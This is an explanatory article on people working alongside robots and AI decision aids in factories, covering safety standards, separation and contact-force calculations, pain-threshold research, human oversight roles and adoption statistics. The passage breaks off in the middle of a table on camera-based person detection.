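# People working with robots and AI on the factory floor: safety, ergonomics, trust and human oversight

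## People, robots and AI advice on the factory floor

Factory workers share tasks with robots and with artificial intelligence (AI), which here means software that has learned from examples to recognise, predict or choose. For most of the history of industrial robots, a fence separated the arm from the worker, and people dealt with the robot mainly when they programmed, loaded or repaired it. Robot makers now also sell arms that can run without a fence, and AI systems do some of the looking and judging that inspectors, maintenance technicians and line supervisors once did alone. Engineers, psychologists and lawyers who study these arrangements ask whether the machine can hurt the worker, how the work affects the worker over months and years, and whether the worker can catch the machine's mistakes.

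One shift at an imaginary electronics plant illustrates the main ways people work with robots and AI. The plant's stations are similar to those in *The Human-Centric Factory*, an article on automation from Fraunhofer, a German applied-research institute.

An assembler builds power supplies at a bench she shares with a robot arm, with no fence between them. The arm picks a metal heat sink from a tray, swings round and holds it out. She takes it and screws it into place while the arm fetches the next one.

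Further down the hall, circuit boards pass under a camera. An AI model, trained on thousands of pictures that people labelled as sound or faulty, scores how likely each board is to have a bad solder joint. An inspector sees the picture and the score, examines the board itself, and decides whether to pass it, send it for repair or scrap it. The camera and model form an AI decision aid, a system that gives a worker a score, warning or recommendation and leaves the decision to the worker.

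A supervisor watches the line that prints solder paste onto bare circuit boards. An instrument measures each deposit of paste, and software compares the measurement with the target and adjusts the printer's pressure before the next board arrives. Nobody approves the changes, but the supervisor follows them on a screen and can stop the line or set the pressure by hand.

Human factors, also called ergonomics, is the study of how people interact with the other parts of a system, and the use of those findings to design work. Physical ergonomics deals with reach, posture, force and repetition, such as how far the assembler has to stretch for the heat sink. Cognitive ergonomics deals with attention, memory and judgement, such as whether the inspector still looks hard at a board after the two hundredth reassuring score. Organisational questions also matter, especially who sets the pace. *Human factors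 and cognitive ergonomics in advanced industrial human-robot interaction* (Billing, Fraboni and colleagues, 2025), an editorial to a collection of studies on industrial robots, groups the effects under safety, performance and wellbeing. It lists excessive workload, lack of control and job insecurity as safety risks, along with collisions and crushing. A change that improves one of the three may worsen another. For example, an arm that holds out parts faster may raise output but wear the assembler down. A robot partner can also reduce performance. In one study in the collection, people who searched for defects with a robot found fewer, on average, than people who searched alone.

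### How closely a person and a robot share work

Researchers commonly distinguish three degrees of sharing, although they differ on exactly where the lines fall.

In **coexistence**, a person and a robot work near each other without a fence, but each has its own area and task. If the arm filled trays at one end of the bench while the assembler built power supplies at the other, they would coexist.

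In **cooperation**, the worker and the robot share a workspace and a goal but do separate steps, usually in turn. The robot arm presents the heat sink, and the worker mounts it. Most of the work at her station is cooperation.

**Collaboration** in the strict sense means that the worker and the robot work on the same piece at the same time. The arm would hold the housing and tilt it while she drove the screws, and her next movement would depend on what the arm was doing.

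The degree of sharing largely determines what can go wrong. In coexistence, the arm endangers the assembler mainly when she strays into its area. In cooperation, her hand has to enter the arm's reach many times an hour, so the designers must plan for every entry. In collaboration, contact between the two is part of the task, and the arm also partly determines her posture and rhythm. A single work cycle can include all three degrees, which is one reason a label on the robot is a poor guide to the danger at the bench.

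Committees revised the international safety standard for industrial robots in 2025. It has two parts: ISO 10218-1 is for robot manufacturers, and ISO 10218-2 is for the firms that build robots into workplaces. The United States adopted both as R15.06-2025. In *ANSI and A3 Publish Revised R15.06 Industrial Robot Safety Standard*, van der Hoeven reports that the revised text discourages the word "cobot", short for collaborative robot, because collaboration is a feature of the application, not the robot. A collaborative application is a robot task designed so that people and the robot can share a workspace during operation.

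The assembler's robot arm may be light, slow, quick to stop on contact and sold as a cobot, but if the heat sink it carries has sharp fins, a gentle push against her face can still cut her. The hazard comes from the part, the gripper, the path and the height of the bench, none of which the robot's manufacturer chose. Conversely, a heavy conventional robot can run in a collaborative application if scanners detect an approaching person and stop it in time. The growth of the standard is consistent with this reasoning, as the part for manufacturers went from 50 pages to 95, while the part on installation went from 72 to 223. In everyday speech, "cobot" still means a robot arm sold for collaborative applications.

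### Four stages that a machine can take over

The degrees of sharing describe how people and robots occupy a space, so they are of little use for the inspector and the supervisor, who share a judgement with a machine but rarely touch it. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, published in 2000 by the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens and the engineer Thomas Sheridan, sets out the most widely used scheme for their kind of work. It divides any task into four stages, based on a simplified account of how people process information: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A designer can automate each stage separately and to a different extent. Each station therefore has four levels of automation, one for each stage, and these levels differ between the three stations at the plant.

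| Stage | Robot arm and assembler | AI camera and inspector | Self-adjusting line and supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Sensors locate the tray and the part | Camera photographs the board; the inspector also looks | Instrument measures the paste |
| Analysing it | Software works out positions | AI model computes a score; the inspector forms a view | Software computes the gap from the target |
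| Deciding | Program selects the next movement | Inspector | Software selects a new pressure |
| Acting | Arm presents the part; the assembler mounts it | Inspector passes or removes the board | Printer changes its pressure |

For the deciding stage, the three researchers used a ten-step scale based on earlier work by Sheridan. At step 1 the computer offers no help. At step 4 it suggests one option. At step 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at step 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. At step 7 it acts and then informs the person. At step 10 it decides and acts without regard to the person. Small changes in software can move a station several steps along this scale. If the plant's engineers replace the score shown to the inspector with the word "reject", the model moves from analysing to deciding, and the inspector now agrees or disagrees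 with a verdict instead of weighing a number. If they also add a gate that diverts the board unless he objects within three seconds, the station goes from step 4 to step 6.

Three common terms describe a person's role between a machine's decision and its action. With a **human in the loop**, the action waits for a person's decision, as at the inspector's station. With a **human on the loop**, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene, as on the supervisor's line. With a **human out of the loop**, the system decides and acts, and nobody can intervene in time. Human oversight is the general term for a person's duty and ability to understand, check, overrule or stop an automated system, whichever of these roles the person has.

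A station's name may not show that its worker is in the loop for some items and out of it for others. Fraunhofer describes an inspection system that identifies common defects independently and refers only unusual ones to people. The worker is in the loop only for the boards referred to her, so if the model passes a faulty board with high confidence, she never sees it, however skilled or alert she is. The same article describes a different arrangement for maintenance, in which an AI model predicts which component will need attention and a worker makes further checks before deciding whether to service it. That worker is still in the loop only for the warnings, so nobody is alerted if a bearing wears out without triggering one.

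Some practitioners think that the on-the-loop role should not exist in production. In *AI Systems May Be Creating Hidden Risk on the Factory Floor*, Moore (2026) interviewed Chris Draper, chief executive of morriganAI, who calls such systems "incredibly dangerous". He argues that people who watch a machine that usually works grow comfortable and stop looking. If a system is right 80% of the time, he suggests, the watcher will miss most of the remaining 20%, which would let through more than ten errors on a line of 100 boards. These figures are illustrative and Draper offers no measurements for them, but automation researchers have long been concerned about the mechanism he describes.

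Draper's rule of never putting a person on the loop is harder to accept. He concedes that requiring sign-off on every action leaves little real automation, and a paste printer that corrects itself after each board could not wait for approval. Sign-off doesn't guarantee attention either, since an inspector who confirms several hundred scores in a shift can press the button as absently as a supervisor can watch a screen. Draper himself calls the in-the-loop role the one that companies most often get wrong. A more useful test is how much harm the system can do before a person notices. Watching may be good enough for a drifting printer, which spoils some boards that the plant can repair or scrap, but it is a poor plan where a single wrong action could injure someone.

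### Protection from the machine and correction of the machine

People use "human in the loop" both for keeping workers safe from machines and for having workers correct machines' mistakes, though the two tasks have little in common.

The limits on the robot arm's speed or force have to protect the assembler even when she is tired, turns to answer a colleague, or reaches for a dropped screw. They shouldn't rely on her vigilance, because an arm moving at one metre per second covers half a metre in the half second she might need to notice it and react. The automatic stop is, and should be, an out-of-the-loop system, which means it acts without anyone's approval, because more human control here would make her less safe.

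The camera cannot injure the inspector, whose job is to correct the model. He is useful only if he sees what it missed or overrules it when it is wrong. To do that, he needs to pay attention, know solder joints, have enough seconds to check each board and have the authority to reject a board that the system has passed. The station can look properly staffed even when any of these is missing.

Protection and correction also require different tests. An engineer can check protection before the shift begins by measuring the stopping time with a stopwatch and the contact force with a gauge. To check correction, somebody has to slip boards with known faults into the stream and count how many the inspector catches with the AI score in front of him, as inspection experiments do. A plant can pass one test and fail the other. In a single shift, the supervisor needs protection when he opens the printer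 to clear a jam and the means of correction when he returns to his screen. A switch that cuts the power when he opens the cover protects his fingers but does not help him notice a bad pressure setting. Legal duties of human oversight mostly concern correction, so a company cannot fulfil them with guards alone.

### How widespread robots and AI are in factories

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's association, publishes the standard count of industrial robots. Its *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (September 2026) reports that the number in operation rose by 9% in 2025 to a record 5 million, more than double the number seven years earlier. Factories installed over 600,000 robots that year. China installed 354,000 of them, or 59%, followed by the United States with almost 38,500, Japan with 36,219, South Korea with 30,000 and Germany with fewer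 than 25,000. The IFR expects 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. Electronics plants are a typical setting. In China, the electrical and electronics industry was the largest buyer, with 96,400 robots, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026), which draws on the same data.

Manufacturing workers far outnumber robots. The world average is 152 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, or one robot for about 66 people, according to IFR's *Press Releases* (2026). The ratio is one to 21 in Germany and one to nine in South Korea, which has the most robots per employee.

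Few of these robots are cobots. Cobots made up nearly 12% of the world's robot installations in 2024, according to Inzonex's *State of Industrial Automation & Robotics 2026* (2026), a commercial compilation of IFR data. RoboticsTomorrow's *Robot Orders Grow 6.6% in 2025 as General Industries Drive Broader Automation* (2026) reports that the Association for Advancing Automation, a trade body, counted orders for 7,212 cobots in North America in 2025. These were 19.6% of all robots ordered but 10.7% of the money spent, so a cobot cost on average about half as much as other robots. In the last quarter, cobots' share of orders reached 28.6%. None of these figures measures how many people work within reach of a robot, because some buyers put cobots behind fences and some conventional robots run in collaborative applications.

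AI use is harder to count because the result depends heavily on how the question is worded. Every two weeks, the U.S. Census Bureau asks a representative sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. In early May 2026, 19.8% of all businesses had, according to the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). In manufacturing the share was about 13%, according to an analysis of the survey in Digit Software's *AI Adoption in U.S. Manufacturing Has Quadrupled* (2026). Part of that fourfold rise, which took nearly four years, may come from a change in the survey's wording. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked about AI "in producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about AI "in any business function". The survey also counts each business equally, whatever its size. Across all sectors, 37% of firms with at least 250 employees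 use AI, so the share of factory workers whose employer uses it is probably well above 13%.

Much of this use takes place in the office. Among manufacturers in the European Union that used AI in 2024, 27.1% applied it to marketing and sales and 26.2% to production processes, according to Inzonex's *How EU manufacturers use AI*, which draws on Eurostat data. If American manufacturers divide their use similarly, only three or four in a hundred had AI in production in the spring of 2026. This rough estimate combines two different surveys and will soon be out of date. In Germany, the share of enterprises with ten or more employees that use AI rose from 26% to 37% in one year across all sectors, according to Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026).

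China's statistics bureau gives a much higher figure for factories. In October 2026, its spokesman put the adoption rate of AI in "key scenarios" at more than a third among manufacturers above the official size threshold, according to Yicai's *国家统计局：规模以上制造业人工智能技术重点场景应用普及率超过1/3* (2026). The figure excludes small workshops, which lower the American average.

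## How robot speed and force are limited near people

The robot arm at the assembler's bench has no fence, so limits on its speed, its force or its distance from her have to keep her safe. The integrator, the firm that builds the robot into the workplace, chooses among these limits after doing the risk assessment that ISO 10218-2:2025 requires.

### From risk assessment to safety function

The integrator's engineers list everything people do at the station, including cleaning it, clearing jams and misusing it in foreseeable ways, and note how the arm, the gripper or the heat sink could injure someone. They estimate how severe and how likely each injury would be. Then they reduce the risks in the order set by ISO 12100, the general standard for machine safety. They first change the design, for example by using a rounder gripper or a path that stays below the assembler's shoulders. Next they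 add protective devices, and they use warnings and training for the risks that remain.

A protective device depends on the sensors, wiring and software behind it, so engineers treat each one as a safety function, meaning a machine function whose failure would immediately raise the risk of injury. Each safety function needs a performance level from a to e, where e has the smallest chance of a dangerous failure. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, an article by a member of the ISO robotics committee, lists some of the new default levels. The protective stop, which halts the robot when a scanner detects someone, needs level d. So does the reduced-speed function, which holds the robot to 250 millimetres per second or less. The emergency stop needs only level c, presumably because it is a backup that someone has to press.

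The 2011 edition required level d for safety functions in general. Integrators can now depart from a default if a more thorough risk assessment supports it, and robots too weak to pose a significant hazard are in a separate class with lighter requirements. Nelson Shea (2025), in *Warning! Explicit Content*, reports that robot makers must now provide more than 20 safety functions, compared with just a few in 2011. She led the expert group that revised the standard and expects ISO to withdraw the 2011 edition in spring 2027.

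The rules for shared workspaces changed most. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) compared the editions of the standard clause by clause in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*. The 2011 edition briefly named four methods of collaboration without explaining how to carry them out. A separate technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, supplied formulas and limits in 2016, and the 2025 edition incorporated its content. The formula for the distance between person and robot is now in a binding annex. The contact limits are in an annex that is formally only guidance, but the binding text refers integrators to it and now requires them to measure force and pressure. Since September 2026, European machine builders who follow the standard can presume that they meet the matching requirements of EU machinery law.

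The 2011 edition of the standard included four methods of collaboration. One was a monitored stop, in which the robot stays powered but does not move while a person is in its workspace. The 2025 edition defines monitored standstill as a safety function, and IBF Solutions now counts three types of collaboration: hand-guided control, speed and separation monitoring, and power and force limiting.

In hand-guided control, the worker steers the arm, usually by a handle near the tool. It suits jobs such as lifting a heavy housing into a rack, where the robot carries the weight while the worker guides it into position. The arm moves only while she holds an enabling switch. Because she controls its path, the remaining danger is mostly to fingers near a fixture and to colleagues she has not seen.

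### Keeping the robot at a distance

Speed and separation monitoring means slowing or stopping a robot so that it never reaches a person while moving. A sensor measures the distance between them, and the robot has to come to rest before that distance runs out. The minimum is

S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r·T_r + S_s + C + Z

Here v_h is the person's speed and v_r is the robot's speed towards her. T_r is the reaction time, from when she comes into range until the brakes engage, and T_s is the time the robot then takes to stop. S_s is the robot's braking distance. C allows for how far a hand or arm can reach in before the sensor detects it, and Z allows for errors in measuring the positions of the person and the robot.

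The table applies the formula to two robots. The first moves at 1 metre per second. For the second, it uses the inputs that *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) gives for a small, slow arm: a speed of 0.3 metres per second, a reaction time of 0.08 seconds and a stopping time of 0.15 seconds. The second robot's braking distance assumes that the arm slows at a constant rate. Both columns use a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, the value set by ISO 13855, according to *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026).

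| Term | Distance it covers | Robot at 1.0 m/s | Robot at 0.3 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| v_h(T_r + T_s) | The person walks until the robot stands still | 1.6 × 0.40 = 0.64 m | 1.6 × 0.23 = 0.37 m |
| v_r·T_r | The robot travels before it brakes | 1.0 × 0.10 = 0.10 m | 0.3 × 0.08 = 0.02 m |
| S_s | The robot travels while braking | 0.15 m | 0.02 m |
| C + Z | Intrusion and measuring errors | 0.20 m | 0.12 m |
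| S | Total | about 1.1 m | about 0.5 m |

In both cases the person's walking accounts for more than half of the distance. Slowing the robot therefore helps mainly because a slower robot stops sooner, and using a faster sensor can help just as much. For the first robot, each extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 26 centimetres, 16 from the person's movement and 10 from the robot's.

The result also depends heavily on how fast the engineer assumes the person moves. *Distributed Virtual Model Control* used 0.8 metres per second because the workspace was small, which would reduce the slow robot's distance to about 0.35 metres. ISO 13855 gives 2.0 metres per second for a reaching hand or arm, which makes the distance 0.63 metres. An integrator who used 0.8 metres per second for a bench where the assembler snatches at a falling screw would leave her too little room.

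The allowance C depends on the sensor. For a light curtain, a row of beams across an opening, *Toward Certified Functional Safety* gives C as 8 × (d − 14) millimetres, where d is the size in millimetres of the smallest object that the curtain reliably detects. A curtain that detects 30-millimetre objects needs an extra 128 millimetres of distance, because part of a hand can pass between the beams before the curtain detects it.

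Many cells use a laser scanner that sweeps the floor. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a common arrangement with an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The robot runs at full speed while both fields are empty, slows in proportion to how far a person has crossed the warning field, and stops when the person enters the protective field. If the fields ended at 1.1 and 2.1 metres, the robot would move at half speed when a person was at 1.6 metres. Because the fields have fixed edges, the robot slows down even when its arm is folded on the side away from the person.

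Other systems move the boundary with the arm. In a manufacturing trial, *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) surrounded each link of the arm with an invisible sphere and recomputed its radius from the formula ten times a second, so the spheres grew and shrank with the robot's speed. Production took 11% longer than it would have without safety interventions. A conventional scheme that reduced speed based on distance added more time.

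This method works only if the sensor detects the person, and cameras with learned person detection have their own problems. The formula is also meant for an arm on a fixed base, since ISO (2025) excludes hazards from the movement of robots on mobile platforms. A more basic difficulty is that the assembler has to take the heat sink out of the gripper, well inside any separation distance, so the arm must stand still at every handover. If the arm is to keep moving beside her hands, the integrator has to accept that it will sometimes touch her.

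### Allowing contact within limits

Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps its force and pressure below set limits for each part of the body. It matters whether that part can move away. If the arm bumps an assembler's hand in mid-air, the hand recoils and the force lasts only a fraction of a second. This kind of free impact is called transient contact in standards. If the gripper comes down on her hand while it is resting on the bench, the hand can't move away and the arm may keep pressing, which is called quasi-static contact, or clamping.

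The limits are based on the onset of pain, because a load too weak to hurt much is assumed not to injure. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, trace them to a University of Mainz study and to earlier recommendations on acceptable forces from German accident insurers. The Mainz researchers pressed a probe against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until each reported pain. Both sources concern slow, sustained pressure. For free impact, the specification doubles the limits because tissue tolerates brief loads better, but it keeps them the same for the skull, forehead and face. The 2025 standard leaves all these limits unchanged.

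A programmer cannot enter a pain threshold into a robot, but can enter a speed. To convert one into the other, engineers model the collision as two masses with a spring between them. The masses are the effective mass of the robot, m_R, which is the mass that takes part in the blow, and that of the body part, m_H. The spring is the flesh, with stiffness k. At the moment of deepest compression, robot and body part move at the same speed. By then an amount of kinetic energy equal to ½μv² has gone into the spring, where v is the speed of impact and

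μ = 1/(1/m_H + 1/m_R)

A spring under a force F stores F²/2k. Setting the two energies equal gives the highest speed at which the force stays within the limit:

v = F/√(μk)

The specification calculates a robot's effective mass as half the mass of its moving parts plus the full mass of its load, so an arm with 20 kilograms of moving parts and a 2-kilogram load counts as 12 kilograms. The other inputs come from the specification's body model, which *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces. In the paper's table, the force limit for both the hand and the chest is 140 newtons for clamping and 280 newtons for free impact.

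| Contact | Force limit | Stiffness k | Body mass m_H | μ | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand, free | 280 N | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg | 0.57 kg | 1.35 m/s |
| Chest, free | 280 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg | 9.2 kg | 0.58 m/s |
| Face, free | 65 N | 75 N/mm | 4.4 kg | 3.2 kg | 0.13 m/s |
| Hand, clamped | 140 N | 75 N/mm | no recoil | 12 kg | 0.15 m/s |

A robot is allowed to hit a person's hand more than twice as fast as the chest, even though the hand is three times as stiff and has the same force limit, because the hand is light enough to move away before much force builds up. That advantage disappears if something holds the hand in place, and it shrinks if the rest of the arm moves with the hand. *Adaptive Electronic Skin Sensitivity for Safe Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) assumed that a person's arm weighs 5.6 kilograms, and with that mass behind the hand, the permitted speed falls from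 1.35 to 0.52 metres per second.

The specification is also unclear about contacts that are both clamped and short. Most cobots pull back after a collision, so they may release a trapped hand within half a second. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in *ISO/TS 15066*, found that the specification first defines the two types of contact by whether the body part can recoil, but later also uses how long the contact lasts. They worked out five ways to assess the same trapped hand, each defensible from the text or from published guidance. For the 12-kilogram robot, treating the event as an ordinary free impact gives a speed limit of 1.35 metres per second. Keeping the 280-newton limit but modelling the hand as immovable gives 0.30, and also applying the clamping limit gives 0.15.

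The highest of these figures is hard to defend because it relies on a recoil that cannot happen. Zanella and colleagues likewise recommend the immovable-body model wherever clamping is possible. The middle figure is reasonable for an arm that reliably retracts, and the lowest is reasonable for one that does not. The formula is for planning, and before the cell goes into use, the integrator has to measure the contact with an instrument whose spring and padding simulate the body part.

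The half-the-mass rule for a robot's effective mass also introduces error, because how heavy an arm feels depends on its posture and the direction of the blow. A stretched-out human arm, for example, resists a push along its length more than one from the side. Zanella and colleagues report that the rule usually overstates the effective mass, which makes the robot slower than necessary, but understates it in some postures, which lets the robot move too fast. Calculating the effective mass for each posture would be more accurate but requires detailed data on the robot. Kirschner and colleagues tested four commercial cobots and found reliable joint masses from the manufacturer for only one.

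### Sharp tools and workpieces

Force limits are based on contact that spreads over some area. If the contact area is very small, an arm that stays within the force limit can still exceed the pressure limit and be dangerous.

*Acceptance of Industrial Collaborative Robots by People With Disabilities in Sheltered Workshops* describes an arm set to push with at most about 31 newtons near the participant. Over an assumed contact area of 4 square centimetres, the pressure is 7.8 newtons per square centimetre. Both values are far below the limits for the face, which are 65 newtons and 110 newtons per square centimetre. If the same arm held the assembler's heat sink and a fin one millimetre thick touched her cheek along two centimetres, the same force would act on only 0.2 square centimetres and produce 156 newtons per square centimetre. The force would still be less than half of what the standard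 allows, but the pressure would be about 40% above the limit.

Slowing the robot down would hardly solve this, because the 12-kilogram robot could hit the assembler's face at no more than 4.5 centimetres per second if the fin is to stay within the pressure limit. Even that calculation applies the specification outside its scope, since it covers only blunt contact and, under the specification, designers should avoid sharp contact altogether. Soft joints and quick collision detection limit how hard the arm pushes, but they don't help much because the edge stays just as sharp. The integrator has to cover the fins, turn them away from the assembler, or route the part where it cannot reach her face.

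A narrower contact surface can cause pain at a lower force. In *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, Han, Park and colleagues (2024) swung a pendulum against the upper arms and thighs of 37 young men, using both a broad cylindrical tip and a wedge with a rounded edge. For the upper arm, the pain threshold they derived as a limit was 272 newtons with the cylinder and 168 newtons with the wedge.

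However, pain depends on more than force divided by area. In *The influence of contact body size on superficial and deep tissue pain*, Lucas, Behrens and colleagues (2026) pressed square probes of three sizes against the arms of 11 men. Just above the elbow, the men reported pain at an average of 20 newtons with the 7-millimetre probe, 64 with the 14-millimetre probe and 32 with the 24-millimetre probe. The researchers suspect that larger probes load deeper tissue, but they have not established the cause of this pattern. The sample is very small, but the results give reason for caution about Zanella and colleagues' suggestion that doubling the contact area from one to two square centimetres lets the robot move twice as fast.

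### What the limits cost in time

Ignoring acceleration, a half-metre swing to hand over a part takes the 12-kilogram arm 0.4 seconds at the speed limit for a free hand and 0.9 seconds at the limit for the chest. It takes 3.4 seconds if the arm could clamp a hand and 3.8 seconds if it could strike a face. The layout of the bench therefore affects output more than the robot's top speed does. An integrator who keeps the path below the assembler's head and leaves enough clearance above the bench top can run the same arm several times faster.

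Zanella and colleagues calculated permitted speeds for a light research arm, the Franka Emika Panda, without a tool. The permitted speed near hands fell to 14% of its free-impact value when they used the specification's rule for the robot's mass and assumed that clamping was always possible. If the system could not identify which body part the robot might hit, it had to assume the face, which limited the speed to 0.15 metres per second, or 0.10 with clamping. If the system could confirm that the robot could only hit an arm or a torso with room to recoil, the robot could move more than ten times as fast. Few factories have such a system, partly because the technology is immature and small firms prefer simple installations.

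The two methods also slow the robot at different times. Separation monitoring does not slow it while nobody is near. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) points out that most force-limiting designs assume contact is always possible, so the robot moves slowly even when nobody is near. Some researchers have combined the methods, letting the robot run at full speed when people are far away and limiting its force when they are close. Hartmann and colleagues expect separation monitoring, or plain physical separation, to remain the better choice for fast work.

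A slow arm does not necessarily slow the station. The assembler's arm fetches the next heat sink while she drives screws, so if the screws take her ten seconds, a four-second trip adds no delay. The limits slow production considerably when the robot does most of the work and the person is there only occasionally.

### How well founded the pain limits are

Critics of the limits question the data behind them. In *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022) call most of the specification's values preliminary. Only the pressure limits for clamping come from the Mainz experiment. The force limits and the limits for impact came from a survey of older literature. To replace these values, the team tested 112 volunteers at 28 places on the body. For clamping, they used a hand-cranked press that each volunteer could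 stop with a switch. For impact, they swung a pendulum a little faster each time until the volunteer reported slight pain. The volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones playing nature sounds so that they would not tense their muscles before the impact.

The table sets their proposed force limits for free impact beside those of the specification and the thresholds that Han and colleagues measured.

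| Body part | ISO/TS 15066 | Han and colleagues, cylinder | Han and colleagues, wedge | Behrens and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper arm | 300 N | 272 N | 168 N | 110 N |
| Thigh | 440 N | 311 N | 255 N | 200 N |
| Chest (breastbone) | 280 N | not tested | not tested | 110 N |
| Back of the hand | 280 N | not tested | not tested | 250 N |

The specification has the highest value in every row. The gap is small at the hand but large enough at the chest to change the design of a cell, because a limit of 110 newtons allows the 12-kilogram robot to move at only 0.23 metres per second instead of 0.58. Differences in method explain part of the spread. Behrens and colleagues strapped the body part down and struck it with a foam disc 30 millimetres wide, whereas Han and colleagues let it recoil and used a larger surface. But even their cylinder, the most favourable test, caused pain below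 the specification's limits.

The pressure limits have a similar problem. Behrens and colleagues repeated the Mainz procedure with 11 people and the same kind of probe. The Mainz pressures were on average 2.8 times as high as theirs, and almost seven times as high at the abdomen. Eleven people are too few to overturn the Mainz study of 100, but the Behrens results agree much better with those of Park, Han and colleagues, who tested 90 Korean men and found pressures only about a fifth higher on average (*Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, 2019).

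Another objection is that thresholds differ between people. In the statistical model of Behrens and colleagues, a man's threshold for a blunt blow to the breastbone is about 1.7 times a woman's, although sex made no clear difference at the back of the hand. Their proposed limits assume a workforce that is 70% male. Both Korean studies and the one by Lucas and colleagues tested only men and excluded people with various illnesses. In the Lucas study, repeated measurements on the same man typically varied by about 14%, but the differences between men were far larger, so the variation is not just noise in how people report pain.

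The specification's pressure limits and those proposed by Behrens and colleagues are both set at the 75th percentile of the measured pain thresholds, so three quarters of the people tested had already reported pain at or below the limit. Most workers would therefore find a load at these "pain-based" limits slightly painful, and some considerably so.

Defenders of the limits can answer that slight pain is not injury. Behrens and colleagues cite early findings that bruising or swelling begins at roughly three times the load at which pain begins, and none of their volunteers suffered even slight skin damage. Of the 148 test series that Han and colleagues ran, two reddened the skin and none caused a bruise. This argument is good for the hand, where the specification is close to the measured pain threshold. It is weaker for the chest, where the specification's 280 newtons are 2.5 times the threshold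 that Behrens and colleagues propose, close to the level at which those early findings suggest injury begins. The factor of three is also uncertain, because Behrens and colleagues report that only one pilot study had examined the onset of injury in several people.

Some of the same researchers worry that the limits are too strict, because robots that must never cause more than slight pain may be too slow to be worth buying. Han, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, therefore measured when 40 men began to feel pain and how much they could bear, and Behrens and colleagues suggest debating whether to add the onset of injury as a further threshold. The evidence does not yet support loosening the limits for every body part, because thresholds for injury are poorly known and some of the present values may already be too high. The specification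 describes its limits as open to revision when better data arrive. Until then, an integrator who expects contact with the chest can plan with the lower measured value and accept a swing that takes 2.2 seconds instead of 0.9.

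## Learned perception and walking robots in safety systems

The scanner and the force limit protect the assembler only while their parts work. If a sensor dies or a brake fails to engage, the arm may keep moving at full speed as she reaches for a heat sink. Engineers therefore rate every safety function by how rarely it fails. They have established methods for rating switches, scanners and brakes, but these fit poorly when a neural network, a trained statistical model, has to find people in camera images, or when the robot falls over without power.

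### How a safety function earns its rating

ISO 13849-1 defines performance levels a to e, each with a permitted rate of dangerous failures per hour. A failure is dangerous if it leaves the safety function unable to act when someone needs it. A scanner fault that stops the robot for no reason is a safe failure.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Highest permitted rate, as one failure in |
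|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 years of continuous running |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 years |
| e | below 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 years |

Engineers can't observe a scanner for 114 years, so they calculate the rate from the parts and their arrangement. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, by four Siemens engineers, illustrates the method with an emergency stop. A button detects the demand, a safety controller evaluates it, and two contactors (heavy-duty electrical switches) cut the power to the motors.

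Either contactor can cut the power alone, so the stop still works if the other one welds shut. The controller checks that both have opened and blocks a restart if either has not. Without this check, a contactor could stay welded for years, and the worker would depend on the other one without knowing it. In the Siemens example, the checks detect at least 99% of dangerous failures.

Redundancy helps less than it would if components failed independently. Suppose each contactor welds shut once in a million hours and the controller checks both every eight hours. If the failures were independent, both would weld within the same eight hours only about eight times in a trillion hours. But a current surge that welds one can weld the other too. If one weld in ten has such a shared cause, a conservative value that the Siemens engineers also use, the pair fails once in ten million hours. The second contactor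 then makes failure ten times rarer, instead of more than 100,000 times rarer. ISO 13849-1 therefore has designers score measures that protect against shared causes, such as separating the wiring or using different technologies, and sets a minimum of 65 points out of 100.

In the Siemens example, the button and controller together have about 6 dangerous failures per billion hours. Level e allows 100, which leaves about 94 for the contactors.

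These figures cover only parts that break. They exclude design errors, such as a program that ignores the button in one operating mode, because such errors are present from the first day. To guard against design errors, the standard relies on disciplined development, in which engineers write down what the function must do and test each requirement.

### Missed people and failure rates

Suppose the integrator replaces the scanner at the bench with a camera that takes ten images a second and a neural network that detects a person in 99.9% of the images that contain one. Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, tested a camera system on data in which a person spends 2.3 minutes of each hour in the robot's workspace. The integrator's camera would take 1,380 images of that person per hour, and the network would miss the person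 in one or two of them. Performance level d, a common target for collaborative applications, allows one dangerous failure in a million hours.

Failing to detect a person in a single image may do no harm, because the next image arrives a tenth of a second later. Suppose instead that only five misses in a row are dangerous, since a person can walk 0.8 metres in that half second. How often five misses occur in a row depends almost entirely on whether misses cluster. In the table, the detection rate stays at 99.9% and only the chance that one miss follows another changes.

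| Chance that a miss follows a miss | Gaps of at least half a second | Average time between gaps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent images) | 1.4 × 10⁻¹² per hour | about 80 million years |
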